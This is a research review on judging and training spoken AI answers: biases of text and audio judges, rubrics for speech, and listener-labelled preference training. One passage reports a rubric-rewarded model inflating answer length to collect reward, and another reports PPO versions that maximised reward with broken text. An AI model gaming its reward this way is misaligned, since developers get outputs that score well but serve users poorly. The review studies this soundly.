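Every trained version should use the same requests, algorithm, value of $\beta$ and number of training steps. The candidates should come from a text assistant that uses lists only some of the time, or the judges will rarely disagree. All groups should label every pair, because separate rules for discarding close calls could leave each version with different pairs.

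A new group of people would then listen once, without a transcript, to answers to requests that weren't in the training data. They would say which answer they prefer and whether each is too long, then answer a few questions about the content. If the listener version did better than the reader version, it would matter whether people heard or read the answers they labeled. If the reader and text-judge versions differed, part of the problem would lie with the AI judge.

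The listening test would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 preference between two versions at the usual 5% significance level. At a minute per pair, as for the two kettle answers, that is 13 hours of listening. Labelling enough pairs for training would take much longer, but the Amazon researchers already have a set of answers that people compared by ear. A text judge could label the same pairs, and researchers could train one model on each set of labels.

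*WavAlign* (2026) offers another starting point. Its developers generate eight spoken answers to each prompt and give each a score from 1 to 5 for meaning and another for sound. They combine the two as

$$u=\lambda s_{\text{sem}}+(1-\lambda)s_{\text{acous}}$$

and normally set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so both count equally. With $\lambda = 1$, the same answers would get labels based only on meaning. Comparing models trained at the two settings would show what ignoring the sound costs. It wouldn't show whether the answers are too long unless one of the two scores took length into account.

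## Can a text judge be instructed to grade for listening?

Developers can instruct a text judge to mark down lists, symbols and surplus detail, and at least one judge applies such instructions much as human readers do. Little evidence shows that the resulting grades match those of people who listen to the answers. The most direct attempt, with a Japanese speech model, raised the model's score on a speech-oriented test, but that score came from another text judge. Even less evidence supports simply telling a judge not to favour long answers.

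### Rubrics for spoken answers

The smallest change is to add conciseness to the judge's rubric. *CoSTA* (2026), a paper on making spoken dialogue models more efficient, includes a 1-to-5 scale for a judge that reads transcripts of the user's request and the model's reply. In *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026), GPT-5 applies a shortened version of that scale.

Mengjie Zhao and colleagues at SB Intuitions in Tokyo wrote a different rubric for *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*. The two scales compare as follows:

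| Score | Zhao and colleagues | *CoSTA* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic factual errors, or ignores the instruction | Largely irrelevant or wrong |
| 2 | Some errors, incoherent Japanese or needless refusals | Partly relevant, but inaccurate or incomplete |
| 3 | Accurate, but with Markdown, bullet points, web addresses or phrases like "as shown below" | Mostly accurate, but wordy or with unnecessary details |
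| 4 | Accurate, in natural spoken Japanese, with nothing a voice can't say | Accurate and concise |
| 5 | Also very easy to listen to, with short sentences and conversational markers | Exactly the information needed |

The written-style kettle answer should get a 3 on either scale, but for different reasons. If a developer deleted its symbols and turned its labels into sentences, it could get a 4 on Zhao and colleagues' rubric even at well over 100 words, because none of the five levels mentions total length. It could still get only a 3 on the *CoSTA* scale because of the note on citric acid. But that scale has no rule against Markdown and no guidance for the judge on how much a listener can take in.

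*DiffuSpeech* (2026) includes length in a filter for spoken training data, but gives it little influence. A language model grades each answer on seven criteria, whose weights total 8. Correctness and oral suitability each have a weight of 1.5, independence from anything visual has 1.2, and suitable length has 0.8. To pass, an answer needs an overall score of 3.5 and at least 3 on each of the first three of these criteria. If the grades run from 1 to 5 and the overall score is their weighted average, an answer with a 1 for length and a 4 for everything else gets 3.7 and passes. The filter can therefore reject an answer for containing a table, but it won't reject an otherwise good answer for being too long unless the judge also lowers its grade for oral suitability.

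Developers can also train a judge for this purpose instead of prompting a general one. *GSRM* (2026) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 11,000 dialogue samples to score how natural transcripts are as conversation. The model's criterion for spontaneity favours colloquial words, contractions and mild slang, so a chatty answer could meet it at almost any length.

### A Japanese model trained on suitability scores

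Zhao and colleagues used a speech-oriented judge for training as well as testing. Their model takes in speech and writes text for a synthesiser to read aloud. It connects Whisper's speech encoder to Sarashina-7B, a Japanese language model, through a small layer. The researchers see Japanese as a good test case because its spoken and written forms differ sharply, for example in polite verb forms and sentence-ending particles.

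Their preference pairs came from three sources. The first was their Japanese translation of SpeechPref, the Amazon researchers' collection of listeners' choices. The other two supplied only requests, which were spoken instructions from InstructS2S-200K and the opening turns of casual conversations from DeepDialog. The model wrote several answers to each of these requests, and another language model, gpt-oss-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for suitability as speech.

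The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one if it scored at least 90 points and more than 1.5 times as high as the rejected answer. This filter removes close calls, but it also drops every request for which the model never wrote a highly rated answer. The training data therefore contains no examples of the requests the model was worst at answering in a spoken style.

Training combined DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers:

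$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right]$$

The second term raises the probability of the preferred answer regardless of the rejected one. The researchers tried values of $w$ from 0.5 to 0.99, and higher values generally gave better speech scores. They conclude that the model learns more from the contrast between the two styles than from imitating the spoken one. Imitation was most harmful with DeepDialog, where heavy training on small talk made the model worse at following instructions.

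For testing, the researchers adapted ELYZA-tasks-100, a set of 100 written tasks in Japanese. They removed tasks that make no sense in speech, such as writing an email, which left 36 for a written-style test. To build the spoken version, *SpokenElyza*, they had gpt-oss-120B rewrite the reference answers without lists, Markdown or complicated sentences. Two answers were still too long, so the spoken test has 34 items. A third language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, graded both tests, using the original criteria for the written one and the new rubric for the spoken one.

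The researchers also tried a system prompt that told the model to answer conversationally. The last three columns of the table give their surface measures of the answers on the spoken test:

| Version | Written-style test | Spoken test | Words | Dependency depth | Non-vocalizable content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.97 | 2.91 | 326 | 6.38 | 13.5% |
| Original with spoken prompt | Not reported | 2.94 | 66 | 5.06 | 3.7% |
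| Trained | 3.78 | 2.97 | 302 | 6.42 | 12.7% |
| Trained with spoken prompt | Not reported | 3.44 | 78 | 4.97 | 3.2% |

(Japanese has no spaces between words, so a program decides where each one ends. These counts aren't directly comparable with English ones.)

Zhao and colleagues report an 18% improvement on the spoken test and a 5% drop on the written one. But these figures come from different versions, since the improvement depends on the spoken prompt and the drop was measured without it. The table gives no written-style score for the version that reached 3.44, the one a developer would want to use, so we don't know whether its written score fell or by how much.

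### Length explains neither result

Shorter answers probably don't explain the drop from 3.97 to 3.78. The researchers measured the drop without the spoken prompt, and without that prompt the trained model still averaged 302 words on the spoken test, only 24 fewer than the original. Its answers on the written test were probably about as long, since the 34 spoken items come from the same 36 tasks.

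Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop: speech models tend to be less capable than cascades, and the written test doesn't distinguish between written and spoken style. Neither explains a drop between two versions of the same speech model whose surface style barely changed. If the drop is real, a slight loss of general ability seems more likely. The score also depended on which parameters were trained. Adjusting mainly the weights that control attention across the whole network gave the 3.78, while retraining the top four layers gave 3.61.

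The speech score depends on more than brevity. The spoken prompt alone made the original model's answers four fifths shorter and removed most of the unpronounceable content, but it raised the score by only 0.03. Training on top of the prompt added another 0.50, although the answers grew from 66 to 78 words and the other two measures hardly changed.

Something else must have improved, or at least changed in a way that raised the judge's ratings. Zhao and colleagues think the prompt alone may have made answers too short and that training made them more complete. The trained model may also have used more natural spoken Japanese, which counts of words and symbols don't measure.

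The rubric makes these explanations hard to separate because it puts accuracy and style on one scale. An average near 3 could mean that almost every answer was accurate but in a written style, or it could come from an even mix of well-phrased answers that scored 4 and faulty ones that scored 2. The original model's long, symbol-heavy answers and its short prompted ones got nearly the same average, perhaps for different reasons. Counting how many answers received each score would help to settle this.

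Training without the prompt changed the score on the spoken test by only 0.06 and had little effect on length. So the suitability scores seem to have helped the model answer well once a prompt had told it to speak, but they didn't turn a written-style model into a spoken-style one on their own.

### Small tests and three models

The tests are small enough to convert the averages back into points. If each answer received a whole-number score, the four averages on the spoken test correspond to totals of 99, 100, 101 and 117 points over 34 items. The prompt alone added one point, training alone added two, and the two together added 18. The drop on the written test was seven points over 36 items.

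Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. If the change on a single item has a standard deviation of about one point, the drop on the written test is roughly one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The gain from training on top of the prompt is nearly three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. However, the researchers compared several datasets, weights and sets of parameters on the same test items, and the best of many results tends to be partly due to chance.

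The study also relied mostly on language models at every stage. The trained model wrote the candidate answers, gpt-oss-120B scored them and rewrote the test's reference answers, and Qwen2.5 graded the final outputs. It helps that the final judge came from a different family than the one that labelled the training data. But both judges read text, so they may misjudge what sounds good in the same way. The researchers support their claim that Qwen2.5 agrees closely with people by citing a 2023 paper about evaluation with GPT-4, which can't have tested Qwen2.5.

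One native Japanese researcher listened to every rewritten reference answer in a synthetic voice and corrected those that needed it. This was a useful check on the test, but Zhao and colleagues report no listening test of the trained model's own answers. The top level of their rubric requires outstanding "listenability", which the judge could only infer from the words.

The experiment also didn't include a version trained on ordinary text labels, and some of the training pairs carried listeners' choices, so it doesn't show how much the speech-oriented instructions to the labelling model contributed. The result is encouraging for the combination of prompt, listener labels and model scores, but it shows much less about the judge alone.

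### Agreement with people who read

*EVA-Bench* provides better evidence that a text judge can apply a rubric written for listeners. Its judge, GPT-5.2, rates each turn of a voice agent's conversation from 1 to 3 for conciseness. The rubric names four faults: filler, too much information in one turn, lists read out in full, and more detail than the situation calls for. A single minor fault lowers the rating to 2, and one that would seriously hinder a listener lowers it to 1.

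Two linguists rated a separate set of 63 conversations. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, which is about the best result this comparison could show. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.823 between the judge and the linguists and 0.825 between the two linguists.

The linguists read the conversations, however. They also saw ratings and explanations from three candidate judges, including GPT-5.2, without knowing which model had produced which. The researchers supplied these because people found it hard to spot subtle faults in long transcripts, and the linguists checked the explanations against the text. Seeing a judge's reasoning first may still have influenced their ratings. To assess whether the voice pronounced names and codes correctly, the same study had linguists listen to the audio without seeing any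 judge's output. A similar test for conciseness would show whether the rubric predicts what listeners find too dense.

Conciseness also has little effect on which conversations pass the benchmark. The researchers convert ratings of 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.5 and 1, average them over a conversation and set the pass mark at 0.5. An agent that alternated between perfect turns and overwhelming ones would average 0.5 and pass. Fewer than 1% of conversations fell below the mark. The researchers chose a lenient threshold because they think verbosity makes listening worse but does no material harm. Developers who wanted training labels could instead use the ratings, which do vary. The averages for the seven cascades ranged from 0.685 to 0.835.

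### Telling a judge to disregard length

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends two remedies for verbosity bias. A developer can instruct the judge to penalise unnecessary length and focus on the quality of the information, or cut all answers to a fixed length before judging. The second would be a poor choice for speech because it hides how long each answer is. If each kettle answer were cut to its first 45 words, the judge's input wouldn't show that one of them continues for another 60.

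To choose a text judge for answers to questions about recordings, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) compared possible judges with their own grades for 93 answers in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* The first remedy, telling the judge not to reward verbose answers, lowered agreement from 92% to 89%. They report that the judge started to treat length as a sign of correctness instead of checking the fact.

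That difference is about three answers. If exactly three verdicts changed, all for the worse, a result that lopsided would occur by chance 25% of the time. Other changes to the judge's input had effects of similar size. For example, agreement fell from 94% to 90% when the researchers removed the recording's transcript, which the grading rule never mentions.

The task also tested fact rather than style. The judge had to decide whether an answer meant the same as the correct one, so a long-winded correct answer deserved full credit, and an instruction about verbosity could do little to improve the grading. Nesterenko and colleagues' result is a reason for developers to test such an instruction before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the instruction would fail when a judge compares two answers for a listener.

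Some broader fixes improve a judge without removing its taste for written style. Soumik tried nine strategies on written answers, including a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and running each comparison in both orders. None reduced verbosity bias across all the judges. The rubric's five criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which wouldn't obviously discourage long answers. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show how agreement with people and bias can move separately:

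| Instructions to Claude Sonnet 4 | Agreement with human readers | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 58.0% | +0.68 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.2% | +0.49 |
| Rubric and reasoning, in both orders | 69.5% | +0.73 |

The last strategy agreed best with readers but also had the strongest preference for Markdown. A developer who wanted to remove that preference would pick the wrong judge by choosing the one that agreed best with readers.

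Step-by-step reasoning reduced Markdown bias most consistently, but most of the bias remained (Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from +0.76 to +0.60). Step-by-step reasoning may also work less well with small judges. In Nesterenko and colleagues' factual task, a step-by-step rubric lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement from 95% to 88% and made it about 14 times slower. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Developers can easily do the first for speech by stripping the symbols or using a transcript.

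### Separate grades for content and delivery

Thonet and colleagues grade helpfulness and suitability for speech separately. They criticise the Amazon researchers' listener labels for combining the two, which makes it hard to tell why a listener preferred an answer. For the coffee-shop questions, their helpfulness judge breaks the request into individual requirements and checks how well the answer meets each one before giving a score.

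Their preferred training method, called FaST, also breaks suitability for speech into parts. GPT-5.1 looks at pairs of speech-friendly and unfriendly answers and proposes 40 features that distinguish them, such as conversational phrasing or heavy use of abbreviations. A small text judge, Qwen3-4B, then scores each answer from 1 to 5 on every feature. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{f=1}^{40}\lambda_f\,\phi_f(x,y)$$

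Here $\phi_f$ is the judge's score for feature $f$, and $\lambda_f$ is a weight learned from the preference pairs. The language model writes several answers to each request, and the researchers fine-tune it on those with the highest rewards.

With only ten training pairs from the coffee shop, FaST's reward picked the speech-friendly answer in 96.0% of new pairs, compared with 87.1% for a conventional reward model. With 100 pairs, the conventional model was slightly ahead, at 99.6% against 98.4%, but when Thonet and colleagues used the two rewards for training, FaST's still produced better answers. On recipes, however, plain fine-tuning scored higher than FaST for speech-friendliness with 100 examples, and the prompt with 25 rules scored higher with ten.

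People who heard the answers in the coffee-shop listening test described earlier rated the FaST model's above those of the model that had only the prompt. So a text judge's grades, with the right instructions and weights, can help produce answers that sound better to people. However, the pairs used to set those weights were designed to differ in symbols, abbreviations and similar details, which are visible in text, and the raters didn't judge whether answers were too long.

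For length, the wording of the criteria may matter as much as the number of scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a text model trained with rubric-based rewards. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or from about two and a half minutes of speech to six and a half. Longer answers tended to satisfy more of the rubric items that reward including something, but length had almost no relation to the items that reward leaving something out. The researchers don't claim that the rubrics caused the growth, but the pattern is a reason to include items such as "adds no advice the user didn't ask for". The four faults in *EVA-Bench* are already of this kind, and a developer could use them to label preference pairs without giving the judge any audio.

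## Does a judge that hears the audio avoid the problem?

A judge that hears the audio doesn't reliably avoid the problem. Two recent studies found that audio judges prefer longer or wordier speech even where people have no clear preference. In a third study, listeners also tended to choose the longer answer, so an audio judge's preference for length isn't always a mistake. Hearing the audio can help a judge assess how natural a voice sounds, but the models tested were poor at detecting pace and tone.

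An audio judge could detect problems that a text judge misses, but there is no strong reason to expect it to count length against an answer as a person would. A text judge receives the written-style kettle answer as five tidy steps. An audio judge receives 42 seconds of speech, including every "asterisk" that the synthesiser pronounces, so it could detect that the answer drags or that a word is garbled. However, the model turns the sound into a sequence of numbers and can refer back to any part of it while working out a verdict, which doesn't take patience or memory in the way that listening does.

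### Longer answers win the ties

Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioJudge*, tested four audio models on ChatbotArena-Spoken, a set of chatbot answers read out by synthetic voices. They looked at pairs of answers that people had rated as ties, where one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other. An unbiased judge should choose the longer and the shorter answer about equally often.

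| Judge | Chose the longer answer | Chose the shorter answer | Called it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.7% | 39.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0% | 34.2% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.7% | 34.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 49.3% | 37.9% | 12.8% |

The longer answer led by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the bias was statistically significant for every model (p < 0.01). A gap of five tokens is less than two seconds of speech. The results aren't broken down by the size of the gap, so they don't show whether a larger one, like the 60 words between the two kettle answers, would produce a stronger bias.

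The human labels came from people who had read the answers, not heard them. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) report in *Audio Judge*, an earlier version of the paper, that they took two-turn text conversations from Chatbot Arena, had a language model remove those unsuited to speech, and voiced the rest. They kept the original users' votes. A "tie" therefore means that a reader found the two answers about equally good. If listeners like long answers less than readers do, some of those ties should have gone to the shorter answer, and the judges' error is larger than the table shows.

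The main result also relies on labels from people who read the answers. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of up to 0.93 with those readers' ranking, but this doesn't show whether the highly ranked answers were pleasant to hear.

The judge had instructions to consider depth and level of detail, to disregard the quality of the audio and the voice, and not to let length influence its evaluation. The models still favoured longer answers. The experiment therefore shows how audio models grade spoken words, but not how they would grade an answer if asked whether it was easy to listen to.

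Manakul and colleagues argue that the bias does little harm to rankings, because ties make up only about 20% of the data and the longer answers didn't come mainly from particular chatbots. This is less reassuring for preference training, which uses the verdict on each pair. On the full set of 7,800 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the chatbots almost perfectly from audio, with a correlation of 0.97, but it matched the human verdict on only 56% of individual pairs. Guessing among the three outcomes would match 33%.

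The same test compared audio with text as the judge's input:

| Judge | Original text | Audio | Transcript from a small recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 56.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.3% | 55.6% | 53.0% |

These results give no sign that hearing an answer changed what the models valued in it, though a model could have reached different verdicts each time with similar accuracy. The small advantage of audio over the transcript is probably due to the speech recogniser's mistakes.

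### Wordier sentences win on "speech quality"

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested how six speech judges responded to controlled changes in recordings. Four were models trained to rate speech, and the other two were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of the six could compare two recordings directly. The judges had to rate naturalness or overall speech quality, so the choice of words should have mattered little.

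To test what they call content richness, the researchers used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one from Wikipedia and the other a simplification written by a person. The same synthesiser spoke both in the same voice. One simplified sentence is "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide." The original has 16 words and begins "The name Perth has hence been used". The "richer" Wikipedia sentence therefore mainly adds words rather than facts, and it was written to be read, not heard.

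Each judge heard every pair in both orders. A win for the richer sentence counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so 0.5 means no preference. Fifteen people also compared recordings, including 18 pairs from this test.

| Who compared the recordings | Preference for the richer sentence |
|---|---|
| UniSRM | 0.85 |
| SQ-LLM | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 |
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 0.57 |
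| Average of the five judges | 0.71 |
| Listeners | 0.55 |

The 95% confidence interval for listeners runs from 0.46 to 0.63, so they may have had no preference. Four of the five judges are above that range. People heard only 18 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The judges responded to the richer recording's additional wording rather than its length. When the researchers padded the simpler recording with silence to match the length of the richer one, the judges on average preferred it less than the unpadded version (0.41). Saying the simple sentence twice didn't help either (0.46). The judges still preferred the richer sentence to the padded one (0.70). Hu and colleagues found something similar with a text judge, which marked down answers that merely repeated themselves.

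This may explain why an obvious fix failed. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence its evaluation, its preference for the richer sentence fell only from 0.701 to 0.695. If a judge is reacting to the wording, an instruction about length doesn't address the cause. An instruction about surplus words might work better, but the researchers didn't try one.

Scoring each recording separately produced no consistent preference for the richer sentence. But separate scores are less informative, so a developer who switched to them might just replace a bias with noise. In three tests of speech quality by Manakul and colleagues, direct comparisons agreed with human ratings 66% to 71% of the time. Separate scores identified the better recording only 47% to 53% of the time, or up to 59% with worked examples.

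A developer wouldn't learn of the problem from the judges' explanations. In the explanations that Huo and colleagues checked for this test, words about length appeared at most 3% of the time. The judges wrote mostly about general qualities such as naturalness and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech).

The judges didn't exaggerate every preference. When one recording was six decibels louder, they preferred it at a rate of 0.58, and listeners at 0.61. The two groups differed more on emotional speech. Judges slightly preferred a happy voice to a neutral one (0.53), whereas listeners preferred the neutral voice, choosing the happy one at a rate of 0.41.

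The study used single sentences that were not answers to questions. It shows that wording can influence a judge's verdict on sound, but not whether the same judges would prefer a 42-second answer about a kettle to an 18-second one.

### Listeners who also chose longer answers

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of spoken conversations over several turns, compares audio judges with human listeners. People listened to two replies and picked the better one for a stated ability, such as reasoning or responding to the user's tone of voice. After quality checks, 1,602 comparisons remained. Three models made similar comparisons from the audio.

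| Who chose | Chose the longer answer | 95% confidence interval | Duration difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 53.6–59.3% | +4.7 seconds |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 55.2–59.0% | +4.8 seconds |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 56.7–60.6% | +6.0 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 50.1–53.9% | +2.1 seconds |

The last column appears to show how much longer the preferred answers were on average.

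Du and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that all the models have a strong length bias, well above that of people. The intervals for GPT-4o Realtime and Qwen-Omni-Turbo overlap with the interval for people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer less often than people did. Gemini was nearly indifferent to length, and its length preference differed most from that of people. Yet it had the best overall agreement with people of the three models, so a judge's average preference for length is a poor guide to the quality of its individual verdicts.

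The result is evidence against any simple rule that listeners prefer shorter answers. It agrees with the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, in which listeners also rated longer answers higher. The difference in length is small in both cases; 4.7 seconds of speech is about 12 words.

It also doesn't show that people liked the length itself. They were choosing the answer that better displayed some ability, and a weak system's answers may be both short and bad. Du and colleagues report that very short answers did poorly, while length beyond a certain minimum often added redundancy without improving quality. Unlike the listeners in the Amazon survey, the people choosing weren't asked whether an answer was too long.

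An audio judge therefore shouldn't be expected to choose long and short answers equally often, since one that picks the longer answer 57% of the time may be doing what listeners do. It is better to compare the judge's choices with listeners' choices on the same pairs. Ties reported by readers and ratings of single sentences can't show whether the judge and listeners agree on whole answers.

### When a transcript does as well as the recording

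If sound affects people's choices, a judge that hears the audio should predict those choices better than one that has only the words. *Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two collections of human choices between spoken answers, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, once with the recordings and once with transcripts.

One collection, SpeakBench by Manakul and colleagues, has 82 instructions that depend heavily on delivery, such as telling a bedtime story in a whisper. The people who labelled the answers judged the spoken responses. The other collection, S2S-Arena, also tests whether a system notices and uses tone. Chandra and colleagues later added new labels to both.

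| Labels | Guessing | Audio judge | Text judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakBench, original | 33.3% | 51.4% | 59.8% |
| S2S-Arena, original | 50.0% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| SpeakBench, new | 25.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| S2S-Arena, new | 25.0% | 47.5% | 45.9% |

On the original SpeakBench labels, a judge that couldn't hear whispering agreed with people more closely than one that could. Chandra and colleagues infer that these labels give too much weight to content and too little to delivery. For the new labels, one student per collection rated content, voice quality and delivery separately before giving an overall verdict. The students could also mark a tied pair as good or bad, which made four possible verdicts, so guessing scores only 25%.

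The old labels are probably only part of the explanation. When both sets of labels had a winner, they agreed 94% of the time on SpeakBench and 93% on S2S-Arena. They differed mainly on whether two answers were tied. Even with the new labels, which were designed to give delivery proper weight, the audio judge had no clear lead.

The audio judge also seems to have used the sound poorly. When judging delivery alone, it matched the new SpeakBench labels 21.4% of the time, below both guessing and the text judge's 29.8%. The student had called both answers bad in 77% of those pairs, so both judges were far too lenient.

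The words predicted people's choices fairly well even on tasks chosen to test delivery, which gives some support to developers who are considering text labels instead of audio labels. But neither collection measured whether an answer was too long.

### What audio models can and can't hear

An audio judge can only use what it detects. Manakul and colleagues gave GPT-4o-Audio pairs of recordings and asked simple questions about them. In the improved set-up, they joined the recordings into one file and added four worked examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each task.

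| Task | Basic prompt | Improved set-up | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which recording is faster? | 46.9% | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| Do the two pronunciations match? | 46.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| Is it the same speaker? | 61.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Which synthetic English voice is more natural? | 70.5% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

The model assessed naturalness as well as people did, at least when the two voices clearly differed in quality. It was much worse at judging speed, one of the main things that text leaves out. With the basic prompt, its answer often depended on the order of the recordings. In 49% of cases, it called the second one faster whichever order they were played in. This version of GPT-4o-Audio dates from December 2024, and newer models may do better.

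Instructions can also discourage a judge from using sound. When told to consider only content, GPT-4o-Audio kept 73% to 93% of its verdicts, depending on its original choice, after the researchers added noise almost as loud as the speech. Such a prompt is useful for comparing what two answers say, but a developer who wants the judge to catch garbled words needs a different one.

A text judge can sometimes do better than one that hears the audio if a person or another program adds notes about the sounds to the transcript. Du and colleagues found that a model's agreement with people about non-verbal cues was close to zero when it received raw audio. When it received transcripts with notes such as "[laughs]", the correlation was often above 0.85. The notes had already identified the cues, so this isn't a fair comparison of reading and hearing, but it suggests that the models were worse at detecting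 such cues than at judging them.

Chandra and colleagues built a system called TRACE around this idea. Separate programs measure features such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and emotion. A text judge receives these measurements with the transcript and grades content, voice quality and delivery, and a fixed rule combines the grades. On the new SpeakBench labels, TRACE scored 68.6%, about six points above the text judge.

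TRACE's 57.0% on S2S-Arena is slightly below the 57.6% that a program would have scored by always calling both answers bad, since the student had given that verdict in 181 of the 314 pairs. TRACE gained on the other judges mostly by picking a winner less often when both answers were bad. When the student had picked a winner, TRACE identified it 73.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the audio judge and 84.1% for the text judge.

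Cost needn't rule out either approach. With GPT-4o as the judge, grading the roughly 500 SpeakBench pairs cost $12.53 from audio, $4.16 with TRACE and $2.76 from transcripts. At those rates, grading a dataset of 154,301 pairs, the size of Wu and colleagues', would cost about $3,900 from audio and $860 from transcripts. Grading audio would presumably cost more for longer answers, but still far less than paying people to listen for thousands of hours.

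The most defensible use of an audio judge at present is to check whether the voice sounds natural and, with careful prompting, whether it pronounces words correctly. A transcript already shows how much an answer contains, and a developer could add the answer's duration and give a text judge a rubric like the one in *EVA-Bench*. The judge's input would then include the kettle answer's length of 42 seconds, but deciding whether that is too long would still require evidence from people who had listened to such answers.

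## What do listener-trained models and rewriting achieve, and what do they cost?

Training small models on listeners' choices makes their spoken answers more popular, though a good prompt alone did at least as much for a stronger model. When a model has to solve a hard problem and speak briefly in the same text, it can get many more answers wrong. Having a second model rewrite the reasoning for listeners prevents most of these added errors but adds a few seconds of delay.

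### Choices made by ear

*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* introduced SpeechPref, a collection of just over 20,000 preference pairs labelled by people who could only listen to the answers. To get answers that varied in how well they suited speech, the researchers combined three models (Falcon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) with four system prompts and three randomness settings. The prompts ranged from one line about a helpful voice assistant to a version of the detailed radio-style prompt described earlier. These 36 combinations and the human-written answers that came with the requests made 37 sources in total.

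Each labeller heard the request and both answers to the end, with the answers in random order. They then picked the better answer, said how much better it was and gave a short reason. At first, the researchers told them only that the answers came from a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. They later added optional criteria because a few people found the task too open-ended. To qualify, labellers had to agree well with the researchers on ten trial pairs.

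The researchers used these labels to train two small open models, Falcon 7B Instruct and OLMo 7B Instruct. They tried both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that needs a separate reward model. Listeners slightly preferred the DPO version of OLMo and were evenly split on Falcon. PPO was harder to manage. The version with the highest reward sometimes produced broken text or gave every answer the same pattern, so the researchers had to read samples to find a usable version. Most of their results are for DPO.

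### What training adds to a prompt

The researchers tested each model with the six-part prompt, with that prompt plus sample answers, with DPO alone, and with DPO, the prompt and the samples together. Listeners compared each version with the original model on 60 requests. Every version won more often than it lost, by margins of 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points.

With the full combination, listeners preferred the new answer or called a tie in 76.2% of comparisons on average, according to the abstracts of both the preprint and the published version of *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*. The preprint's introduction gives 75.3%. Counting ties as successes matters much more than this discrepancy, because if a third of the comparisons were ties, a model no better than the original would score 67%.

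The effect of the labels is clearer when both versions being compared have the prompt and sample answers but only one has been trained. The trained version led by 19.2 points with OLMo and by 10 with Falcon. On 60 pairs, a 10-point lead is only about six more wins than losses, which could easily be chance, and the OLMo lead is borderline. Against the original Falcon, the version with only the prompt and samples had the higher win rate. Training probably helped, but these tests are too small to show how much.

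The effects on length and symbols also depended on the model:

| Version | OLMo: words | OLMo: non-vocalizable characters | GPT-4: words | GPT-4: non-vocalizable characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 211 | 9.2 | 182 | 35 |
| Six-part prompt | 141 | 5.9 | 37 | 0.45 |
| Prompt and sample answers | 109 | 3.3 | 40 | 0.34 |
| DPO alone | 175 | 5.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DPO, prompt and samples | 96 | 2.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

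The prompt cut GPT-4's answers by 80%, from 73 seconds of speech to 15 at 150 words a minute. It cut OLMo's by a third, while training on listener labels without the prompt cut them by only 17%. Zhao and colleagues' Japanese model also needed a prompt before its training made much difference.

Listeners preferred one of the prompted versions of GPT-4 to the original, or called a tie, 88.3% of the time. Prompted GPT-4 also beat the best of the trained Falcon models by about ten points. A developer with a strong model should therefore start with prompting. The advantage of training is consistency. Only 1.2% of the trained Falcon's answers contained lists or unpronounceable content, compared with the 13.6% reported earlier for GPT-4. Some of that difference comes from Falcon's style, since it used few symbols even before training.

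Labellers' reasons suggest that Falcon learned to ask better follow-up questions, sound more conversational and give shorter answers. They cited these improvements in 37%, 28% and 26%, respectively, of the cases where they preferred the trained version to the one with only the prompt and samples. For example, both versions said who maintains a Japanese expressway, but the trained one also offered more information. Such an offer is pleasant once but could become irritating at the end of every answer, and the study couldn't show this because it tested only single exchanges. The trained Falcon also sometimes skipped the answer and went straight to the follow-up question.

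### Better speech or better answers?

Thonet and colleagues object that SpeechPref's labels mix ease of listening with usefulness, and the way SpeechPref was built supports their objection. Of the 666 possible pairings of its 37 sources, 70% combine different models or a model and a person, so many pairs probably differed in knowledge as well as style.

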